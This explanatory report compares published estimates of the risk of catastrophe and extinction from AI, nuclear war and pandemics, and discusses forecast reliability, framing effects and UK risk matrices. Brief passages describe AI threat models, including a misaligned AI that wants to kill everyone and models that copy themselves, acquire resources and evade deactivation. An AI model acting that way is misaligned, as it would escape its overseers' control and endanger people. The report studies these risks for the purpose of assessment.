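| Event | Period | Respondents | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 billion deaths | 2008 to 2100 | Oxford participants | 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% | Sandberg and Bostrom |
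| Extinction | 2008 to 2100 | Oxford participants | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Existential catastrophe | 100 years from 2020 | Ord | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% | Ord |
| Over 10% die within five years | 2022 to 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 1% | Hadshar |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 to 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | Hadshar |
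| Over 10% die within five years | 2022 to 2100 | AI experts | 12% | – | – | – | Hadshar |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 to 2100 | AI experts | 3% | – | – | – | Hadshar |
| Over 10% die within five years | 2022 to 2100 | Nuclear experts | – | 8% | – | – | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 to 2100 | Nuclear experts | – | 0.55% | – | – | Forecasting Research Institute |
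| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 to 2100 | Biorisk experts | – | – | 1.01% with natural | 1.01% with engineered | Williams |
| Over 10% die within five years | 2026 to 2100 | AI panel, slow progress | 2% | – | – | – | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 10% die within five years | 2026 to 2100 | AI panel, rapid progress | 10% | – | – | – | Forecasting Research Institute |

Figures in the same row are the safest to compare, because the same people were judging nearly the same event over the same period. Almost every row differs from the next in at least one of these respects.

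### When the events differ

The superforecasters' 4% for nuclear war is forty times Ord's 0.1%, but the two figures are for different outcomes. Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, while the 4% is for a war that kills over a tenth of humanity, which people might well recover from. The superforecasters' figure for extinction is 0.074%, close to Ord's 0.1%, so they and Ord may hardly disagree about nuclear war.

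The same mistake distorts comparisons between threats. Comparing Ord's 10% for AI with the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear war makes AI seem two and a half times as dangerous, a ratio that no source in the table supports. Ord's own figures make AI a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' figures make AI about half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but five times as likely to cause extinction.

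No formula converts the probability of one of these events into the probability of another. Anyone who gives existential catastrophe a 10% chance must give extinction 10% or less, since extinction is one form of it. But mass death and existential catastrophe only partly overlap, so a figure for one sets no upper or lower limit on the other.

Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. In the same wave of the panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The chance of an AI catastrophe by that date was 1% to 5%, depending on the speed of AI progress. A headline could call either event a "major AI disaster", but the catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, which is 16 million times the death threshold for the first event.

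*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, can cause the same confusion. For the study, 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI, including cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of power. They gave each risk a more than 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions.

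The panel's experts gave an AI catastrophe at most a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress. The MIT experts' figure is at least twenty times as high, but it also covers much smaller harms. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the MIT study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A wave of fraud could cause losses that large without killing anybody, while the panel's threshold was over 800 million deaths. The two groups might therefore agree about the chance of 800 million deaths.

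It is just as easy to confuse the risk from one cause with the risk from all causes. In his interview, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's head of research, recalled the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI as 6% among AI experts and 1% among superforecasters. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the same institute, confirms that those were the medians for extinction from any cause. The figures for AI were 3% and 0.38%, which he had given correctly earlier in the conversation. Since even he mixed them up, it is worth checking what a single percentage in a newspaper refers to.

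### When the periods differ

Superforecasters judged a nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, and about twice as likely by 2100. Comparing their 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 with their 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 gives a misleading ratio of 400, because the two estimates cover different periods.

The formula for a constant yearly chance, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, can sometimes correct for this. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in roughly the eight years to 2030. If the yearly chance stayed the same, the chance over the 78 years to 2100 would be:

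1 − (1 − 0.005)^(78/8) ≈ 4.8%

Their actual forecast was 4%, so they apparently expected the danger from nuclear war to stay about the same, or fall slightly.

For AI, the same calculation turns 0.01% by 2030 into about 0.1% by 2100, but the superforecasters forecast 2.13%, more than twenty times as high. They expected most of the danger to come after 2030, from systems that did not yet exist. We can therefore convert a ten-year figure for nuclear war into a rough figure for a century, but doing so for AI would leave out most of the risk the forecasters had in mind.

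Small differences between long periods matter much less. Ord's century ends in 2120 rather than 2100. If his 10% for AI were spread evenly, about 8% would fall within 78 years, and that difference is well within his factor of 3.

A later project by the institute shows how much a comparison can shift when both the event and the period change. Karger and his colleagues had 22 people with opposing views on AI discuss the subject for 50 to 100 hours each. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The organisers then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, which included AI causing the population to fall by half or more along with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

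The first pair of numbers alone would mislead a reader into thinking that the sceptics regarded AI as harmless. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. The wider set of outcomes must also explain some of the change, but we can't separate the two effects using the published figures.

Estimates for the same event and period can still differ widely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate for the same event as 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times smaller.

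## How reliable are these estimates, and are they equally reliable for each threat?

Ord's and Fodor's estimates are so far apart that at least one must be far from the truth. Forecasters are less likely to make such large errors when they can consult a record of similar events, and that record is much longer for natural pandemics than for nuclear war or AI.

### The evidence behind each number

Estimates of natural pandemic risk can start from a count of past pandemics. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the 2022 tournament, does this for a question about severe natural pandemics. Centuries of records suggest a chance of about 25% per century, or 20% by 2100. Superforecasters answered 4% and experts 8%, which the blogger considers reasonable because medicine has improved so much. The question must have set a lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity,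 because the superforecasters gave that only a 1% chance.

To estimate the probability of the worst pandemics, researchers can fit a curve to the death tolls of smaller outbreaks and extend it. A common choice is a power law, in which the chance of more than x deaths is

P(deaths > x) = c × x⁻ᵅ

where c and α are constants that researchers estimate from the record. A pandemic that kills 10% of humanity is 100 times as large as one that kills 0.1%. If α is 0.5, the larger pandemic is 10 times as rare, and if α is 1, it is 100 times as rare. For a pandemic that killed everyone, the two curves would differ more than thirtyfold. With so few large outbreaks on record, it can be hard to tell which curve fits better. For engineered pathogens, researchers have hardly any outbreaks to fit.

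No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so analysts study near misses. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Near misses show that the danger is real, but not how close each one came to war. Suppose there have been ten since 1945 and each had the same chance, p, of leading to war. The chance of avoiding war all ten times is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 26%. Avoiding war all ten times is therefore compatible with a chance of one in four each time, or one in a thousand.

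Deterrence theory holds that neither side will attack if both expect devastating retaliation. This may explain why leaders have backed away from crises, but it gives no figure for how often someone will misread a warning. Researchers have better evidence about what would happen after a war began. They can check parts of their climate models against volcanic eruptions and large forest fires, which also send particles high into the atmosphere. But nobody has observed the smoke from a hundred burning cities, and researchers still disagree about soot.

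Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depend on a chain of arguments, which Astral Codex Ten divides into three steps: people build human-level AI, the AI is misaligned and wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. Trends in AI performance are evidence about the first step. Tests of current models provide some evidence about the second, although a more capable system might behave differently. Forecasters rely almost entirely on argument for the third.

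Test results could still change some people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute organised long discussions between worried and sceptical forecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. According to Karger, the sceptics saw only about a 1% chance of this happening by 2030. The two groups were roughly 25 percentage points apart, and even the most informative short-term question would, on average, narrow that gap by only about one point. The institute's written summary gives estimates of 20% and 0.12% for the two groups, a slightly smaller gap than Karger gave in the interview.

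Researchers have no standard method for producing comparable estimates across all these threats. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of methods for existential hazards, describes the results as speculative and notes that researchers have applied newer methods only piecemeal.

### Equal percentages, unequal evidence

Two threats can have the same probability even though one of the figures is much firmer. Suppose 20 outbreaks in 1,000 years suggest a 2% chance of an outbreak each year. If another happens next year, the estimate becomes 21 in 1,001, or 2.1%. Now suppose a forecaster has two theories about AI. She thinks the first, on which the chance of catastrophe is 10%, is 20% likely to be true. On the second, the chance is 0.01%. Her overall estimate is also about 2%:

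0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.01% ≈ 2%

If an experiment then produces a result ten times as likely under the first theory as under the second, the first theory becomes 71% likely and her estimate rises to about 7%. A government that must act today could treat the two 2% figures alike, but one that can wait has more to gain from further research on AI.

Very small probabilities need especially strong support. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

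P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate. Ord and his co-authors used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case.

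A figure such as Fodor's 0.0005% for AI is credible only if the argument for it is very unlikely to be flawed, or if the risk would be small even if the argument were flawed. High estimates are less sensitive to possible flaws. If the argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being flawed, the overall risk is still at least 5%.

### Comparing ranges that overlap

One risk can probably be greater than another even when the ranges around their estimates overlap. The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear war. Suppose we are 90% confident that each is within a factor of ten of the truth. The ranges are then 0.038% to 3.8% and 0.0074% to 0.74%, which overlap widely. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is still about an 80% chance that AI is the greater risk. If the errors tend to go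 in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.8, the chance rises to about 97%, because an error that raises or lowers both figures by the same factor doesn't change their order.

Forecasts can also vary more widely for one threat than for another. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's individual forecasts, excludes forecasts of zero and compares the most optimistic of the rest. At the fifth percentile, the yearly risk of extinction was about 9 in 100 million for nuclear war and 1.2 in 100 million for AI. Nuclear war is the greater risk by a factor of seven in these forecasts, but AI is the greater risk in the medians.

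When answers vary this much, the mean and the median can be far apart. If nine forecasters say 0.01% and a tenth says 10%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is about 1%. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. But an expected-loss calculation needs the mean, because a small chance that the risk is high may account for most of the expected deaths. A comparison between threats should at least use the same kind of average for each.

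### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. These questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with the forecasts.

AI improved much faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

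| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

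Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to prefer medians to any one person's numbers.

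These results are weak evidence about extinction by 2100. The participants' underestimates suggest that powerful AI may arrive sooner than they thought, which would leave less time to make it safe. But according to Astral Codex Ten, most of them already expected human-level AI by 2100, and the main disagreement was about whether it would cause a catastrophe. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their original estimates.

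Forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-term risk. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

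We may not know which forecasts of AI extinction were better even in 2100. If one forecaster gave extinction by then a 3% chance and another gave it 0.38%, they gave survival a 97% and a 99.62% chance. Humanity's survival would therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.03.

A longer track record would hardly help. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, shows this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. Both always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. On ordinary questions, the two would get almost identical scores. To be 95% sure which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

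### How the question changes the answer

People find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart, so their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Alongside the tournament, Karger's team surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The team then showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

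The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate, because the examples may have anchored people to small numbers. When the team removed the smallest examples in a later survey, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant "very unlikely" rather than any particular probability. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction but put the chance at about 15%, which many people would find terrifying.

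As of the 2024 interview, Karger's team had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One staff member at the institute thought these groups would change their answers less than the public did, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most experts already had settled views. That is plausible, but the public's answers fell by a factor of more than 600,000, so even a much smaller effect could matter.

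The format of an estimate affects readers as well as forecasters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as 5 in every 1,000, for chances below 1%, but advises against comparing figures in the "1 in x" form. Some readers think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is larger than 500. Ord's table uses this form, with figures such as 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000, and could lead readers to make the same mistake.

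Even AI experts give different estimates depending on how a question is phrased. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some experts for the year by which an event would have, say, a 50% chance of having happened, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the two groups' answers differed on every prediction, so the paper averaged them.

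Forecasters can also anchor on published figures. Karger recalled that some experts in the tournament based their forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that Ord was "one random philosopher". If later forecasters copy Ord, their agreement with him is not independent evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters to anchor on the tournament's own medians too. A forecaster rewarded for predicting other people's answers could sensibly start from the last published median, and the estimates might then converge without any new evidence.

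### Who chooses to answer

The tournament's experts may take existential risk more seriously than their colleagues do, since they were willing to spend months discussing it. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

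Selection could also have lowered the experts' figures. Karger thought that some of the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters he invited refused because they did not think the risks were serious, so selection probably raised that group's figures. He therefore rejects the assumption that the truth must lie between the two groups' estimates.

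The "experts" may also have known less than that label implies. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, met no one in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he talked to.

### Ratios and levels

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear war. They may think the world is fragile in general, or they may tend to choose larger numbers. Either would raise all their estimates but leave the ratios between them roughly unchanged.

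The tournament's figures for extinction fit this pattern. AI experts gave AI a probability eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and nuclear experts gave nuclear war one seven times as high. The probability for AI was therefore about five times that for nuclear war among both experts and superforecasters. In the public survey, too, the median estimate for extinction from all causes fell 750,000-fold after people saw the list of unlikely events, but the median for AI, as a share of that estimate, only rose from two-fifths to half.

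This is some reason to trust the ranking of two threats more than either probability, but the ratio between them can vary. The experts' AI-to-nuclear ratio for a catastrophe is 1.5, about three times the superforecasters' 0.53, and it compares estimates from two separate groups of people. Ord's ratio is 100. A shared view of the world's fragility also doesn't correct a mistake about one threat, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

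### Ord's estimates for pandemics

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, examines Ord's case for his estimates of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones, and finds little support for either. If the 1 in 30 is much too high, the gap between the risks from AI and pandemics is much larger than in Ord's table.

Ord himself presents evidence that the risk from natural pandemics is low, such as the recovery from the Black Death and humanity's long survival. Thorstad adds that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord responds that most of the remaining danger is a permanent collapse of civilization, but Thorstad finds no argument that this has a 1 in 10,000 chance. He doubts that even 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would produce one such collapse.

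A commenter objected that Thorstad should have imagined 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill more than half of those infected. The correction is fair, because the danger comes from the rare extreme cases. But the commenter did not know how many of the 10,000 would be that deadly, which is the number Ord needs.

For engineered pandemics, Thorstad examines each source of danger that Ord describes:

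- **Laboratory accidents.** Ord lists escapes of dangerous pathogens and discusses experiments that make viruses spread more easily. Thorstad replies that a thousand-page study for the US government modelled at most 80 million deaths from such research.
- **State weapons.** The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists and stockpiled smallpox and plague. Thorstad cites an expert who concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.
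- **Terrorism.** The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 22 people with nerve agents but failed to weaponise anthrax. Thorstad disputes Ord's claim that it wanted to destroy humanity, and says that Ord needs to show that such a group could soon succeed.

Thorstad also notes that the highest published estimate from a power law is orders of magnitude below Ord's. Another commenter replied that past failures are weak evidence about what amateurs will be able to do in 2085, and that nobody could have empirical evidence about that yet. That explains why the evidence is missing, but it isn't a reason to estimate 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000.

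Thorstad's criticism shows that Ord's figures lack support, but it doesn't show that the risk is tiny. Although Thorstad mentions that some probabilities are as low as 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, by the reasoning in *Probing the Improbable*, anyone who proposed such a figure for engineered pandemics would need an almost flawless argument. The ratio of AI risk to engineered pandemic risk is one of the least certain in the comparison. It is 3 in Ord's table and 38 in the superforecasters' medians for extinction.

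### Should governments use these probabilities?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, started a public argument by writing that AI could kill all humans and putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that the public takes a percentage from someone in Hubinger's position for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Shendruk (2026) made a similar complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but restated the figure as a chance by 2030, although Hubinger's decade ends in 2036.

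Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the fullest version of this objection two years earlier. They argue that a government may not restrict people's freedom on the strength of a probability it can't justify to them, and that there are only three ways to justify one:

1. A forecaster can use past cases, as car insurers do. But extinction by AI has no close precedent, and the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of animal species tells us little about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.
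2. A forecaster can calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.
3. A forecaster can ask others to trust their judgement. But judgements vary enormously. Even among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for AI extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. A good record on elections or wars is no evidence of skill here.

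They conclude that such estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers" and probably too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check.

Karger answers that policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them. A legislator's decision to hold a hearing on AI extinction or ignore the subject reflects a judgment about whether the risk is large enough to matter. A published "reference set of probabilities" gives policymakers something definite to disagree with. He compares it to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have conducted since the 1960s, though economists can soon check those forecasts against actual inflation. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting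 site Metaculus, argued in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities also make people accountable for their predictions about AI progress and can complement scenarios and qualitative forecasts.

Karger suggests testing decisions against different estimates. A policymaker can calculate the result with a 0.3% chance of extinction from AI and again with 3%. If the same policy is best both times, the disagreement doesn't matter for that choice. If not, the case for the policy depends on a number nobody knows. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers, his results depended heavily on whether he used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

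Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism doesn't apply to this use, because it doesn't require anyone to believe a particular estimate. They themselves favour policies that would help across a range of possible risks. But they also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. As one reader pointed out, if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

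Narayanan and Kapoor's standards also cast doubt on some estimates for the other threats. Natural pandemics have precedents, at least for moderate death tolls, but there is no close precedent or reliable theory for extinction from nuclear war or an engineered pathogen. If governments should ignore the estimate for AI extinction, they should probably ignore the extinction estimates for these two threats as well, and the argument then gives no reason to rank AI below either of them.

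In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tries to reason about the danger without settling on a number, and writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He describes the debate as a series of layers, starting with the objections that first occur to people, then the usual replies, then the replies to those replies. Until recently, he says, his own objections came from the first layer, including the objection that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He hopes that people who dismiss the risk for such reasons will at least learn that there are answers to their objections, and that they need to respond to them.

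Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are high and he doesn't know how worried to be. He notes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure is the same whether the initial risk is 1% or 30%, provided the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected saving would be about 800,000 lives. Both figures depend on an estimate of how much the work would reduce the risk, and there is no record of past successes on which to base one.

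## How do official assessments put unlike threats on one scale?

Public bodies have to compare threats before better probabilities are available, because they must decide now what to stockpile and which emergencies to rehearse. The UK government places risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. An assessment ordered by the US Congress describes each threat separately and gives numbers only where the evidence allows. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* converts threats into years of healthy life lost, but ranks malicious AI and nuclear conflict above all the others because they could cause human extinction.

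### The UK risk matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks to the country, including floods, terrorist attacks, national power cuts and pandemics. Officials compare them on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact, their term for severity, on the other.

Each risk gets a score from 1 to 5 on both axes. The likelihood bands below come from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The bands for deaths and economic cost come from the previous edition, the *National Risk Register* (2025).

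| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials also look at effects on essential services, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe effects largely determine the overall impact score.

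Officials score one scenario for each risk rather than the threat in general. They choose a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen. Likelihood is the chance of the scenario happening within five years, or within two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because those can change more quickly.

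The shorter period makes malicious risks look less likely than the others. An attack with a 4% chance of happening in two years scores 3 for likelihood. If the danger stayed constant, the chance over five years would be 1 − (1 − 0.04)^(5/2), or about 10%, which would score 4.

### Where pandemics, nuclear war and AI appear

A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and the guide lists it among the country's most significant risks. If the chance of a pandemic stayed between 5% and 25% in every five-year period, the chance of at least one over 75 years would be between 54% and 99%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a natural pathogen killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at only 1%. The two assessments are compatible because the pandemic in the register is a much milder and more common event.

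The register's entry on nuclear war, "Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", scores 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood, with the likelihood score one point lower than in 2025. *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, the government's page for an earlier edition, describes the event as one state misreading another's intentions and launching a nuclear strike in response. The guide doesn't classify this as malicious or non-malicious, so the likelihood of 1% to 5% could cover either two years or five.

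On this matrix, a pandemic in the UK ranks above a nuclear war between other countries on both axes, and officials score mainly the effects in the UK. The public matrix leaves out a nuclear attack on the UK, the kind of nuclear war that would do the country most harm. A separate scenario for such an attack exists at a higher classification, according to a note to the UK government's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, from the 2023 edition.

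Engineered pathogens are harder to find. Large attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons share one entry, which scores 5 for impact and is rated less likely than a pandemic. According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, the most sensitive risks appear in groups, and a group's position is the average of its members' scores. This average can hide one very severe scenario among several milder ones. The 2025 edition also had an entry for the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory, which scored 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood, so officials almost certainly did not have a worldwide outbreak in mind.

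AI is not on the matrix. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. A separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), assesses it along with 25 other chronic risks, such as climate change. The 2025 register argued that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for such enduring and widespread problems.

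That is reasonable for AI's effects on jobs or public debate. It fits loss of control less well, because an AI system that escaped human control might cause a sudden emergency, which is how the government defines an acute risk. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister (Jarvis, 2026) replied that these scenarios were in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's separate AI risk register.

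AI still affects the matrix indirectly. Officials have to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, and the guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The scores for other risks therefore already include part of the danger from AI, but readers can't tell from the matrix how much.

### What a score of 5 covers

The method excludes highly unlikely extremes, which rules out most of the events that people have in mind when they compare AI with nuclear war. Even if it included them, the top band for deaths would hide the differences in their size. If half of the UK's 69 million people fell ill in a pandemic and 1% of those people died, the 345,000 deaths would score 5. An accident that killed 1,001 people would get the same score, as would the death of everyone in the country.

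This matters less for emergency planning, which is the register's purpose. Many disasters have the same consequences, such as overwhelmed hospitals or power cuts, and the government prepares for those consequences whatever the cause. A hospital planner needs a scenario that is demanding but leaves some hospitals working.

Scoring risks one at a time has a drawback even for emergency planning. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) criticised most UK plans for dealing with a single emergency, such as a power cut, rather than several that happen together or set each other off. A nuclear war abroad that disrupted food imports and medical supplies during an epidemic would be spread over several boxes of the matrix, none of which would show how bad the combination was.

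### When a matrix ranks the smaller risk higher

The best-known criticism of the method is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). Cox, a risk analyst, observed that organisations used matrices in areas from terrorism to road building, although hardly anyone had checked whether they improved decisions. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

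The UK's bands can produce this error. Take two invented disasters and score only the deaths:

| Disaster | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6% | 210 | 4 | 4 | 12.6 |
| D | 4% | 900 | 3 | 4 | 36 |

C ranks above D because it has a higher likelihood score and the same impact score, even though D has almost three times the expected deaths. Their probabilities are close but fall on either side of the 5% line, so their likelihood scores differ. The large difference in deaths doesn't affect the impact score because both numbers are between 201 and 1,000.

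The error can be far larger in the top row, which has no upper limit. If C killed 1,500 people and D killed 300,000, both would score 5 for impact and C would still rank higher, even though the expected deaths would be 90 for C and 12,000 for D.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's own example, which applies a rating system from a US military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour. The other spills ten pounds once a week. Both happen often enough to get the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Over a week, the first spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

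Matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. In a passage quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, Cox wrote that they can then be "worse than useless", meaning that a planner would do better to rank the risks at random.

A simple matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything below 0.5 is "low" and anything above it is "high", and that a risk with one high rating ranks above a risk with two low ones. Now take a group of risks whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so that the worse an event is, the less likely it is. Here are three of them:

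| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | One high | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Both low | 0.141 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | One high | 0.065 |

The matrix ranks the middle risk last, although its expected loss is more than twice that of either of the others. Across the whole group, every risk with two low ratings has an expected loss above 0.125, while every risk with one high rating falls below that figure. The matrix therefore misranks every pair containing one risk of each kind, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly on average.

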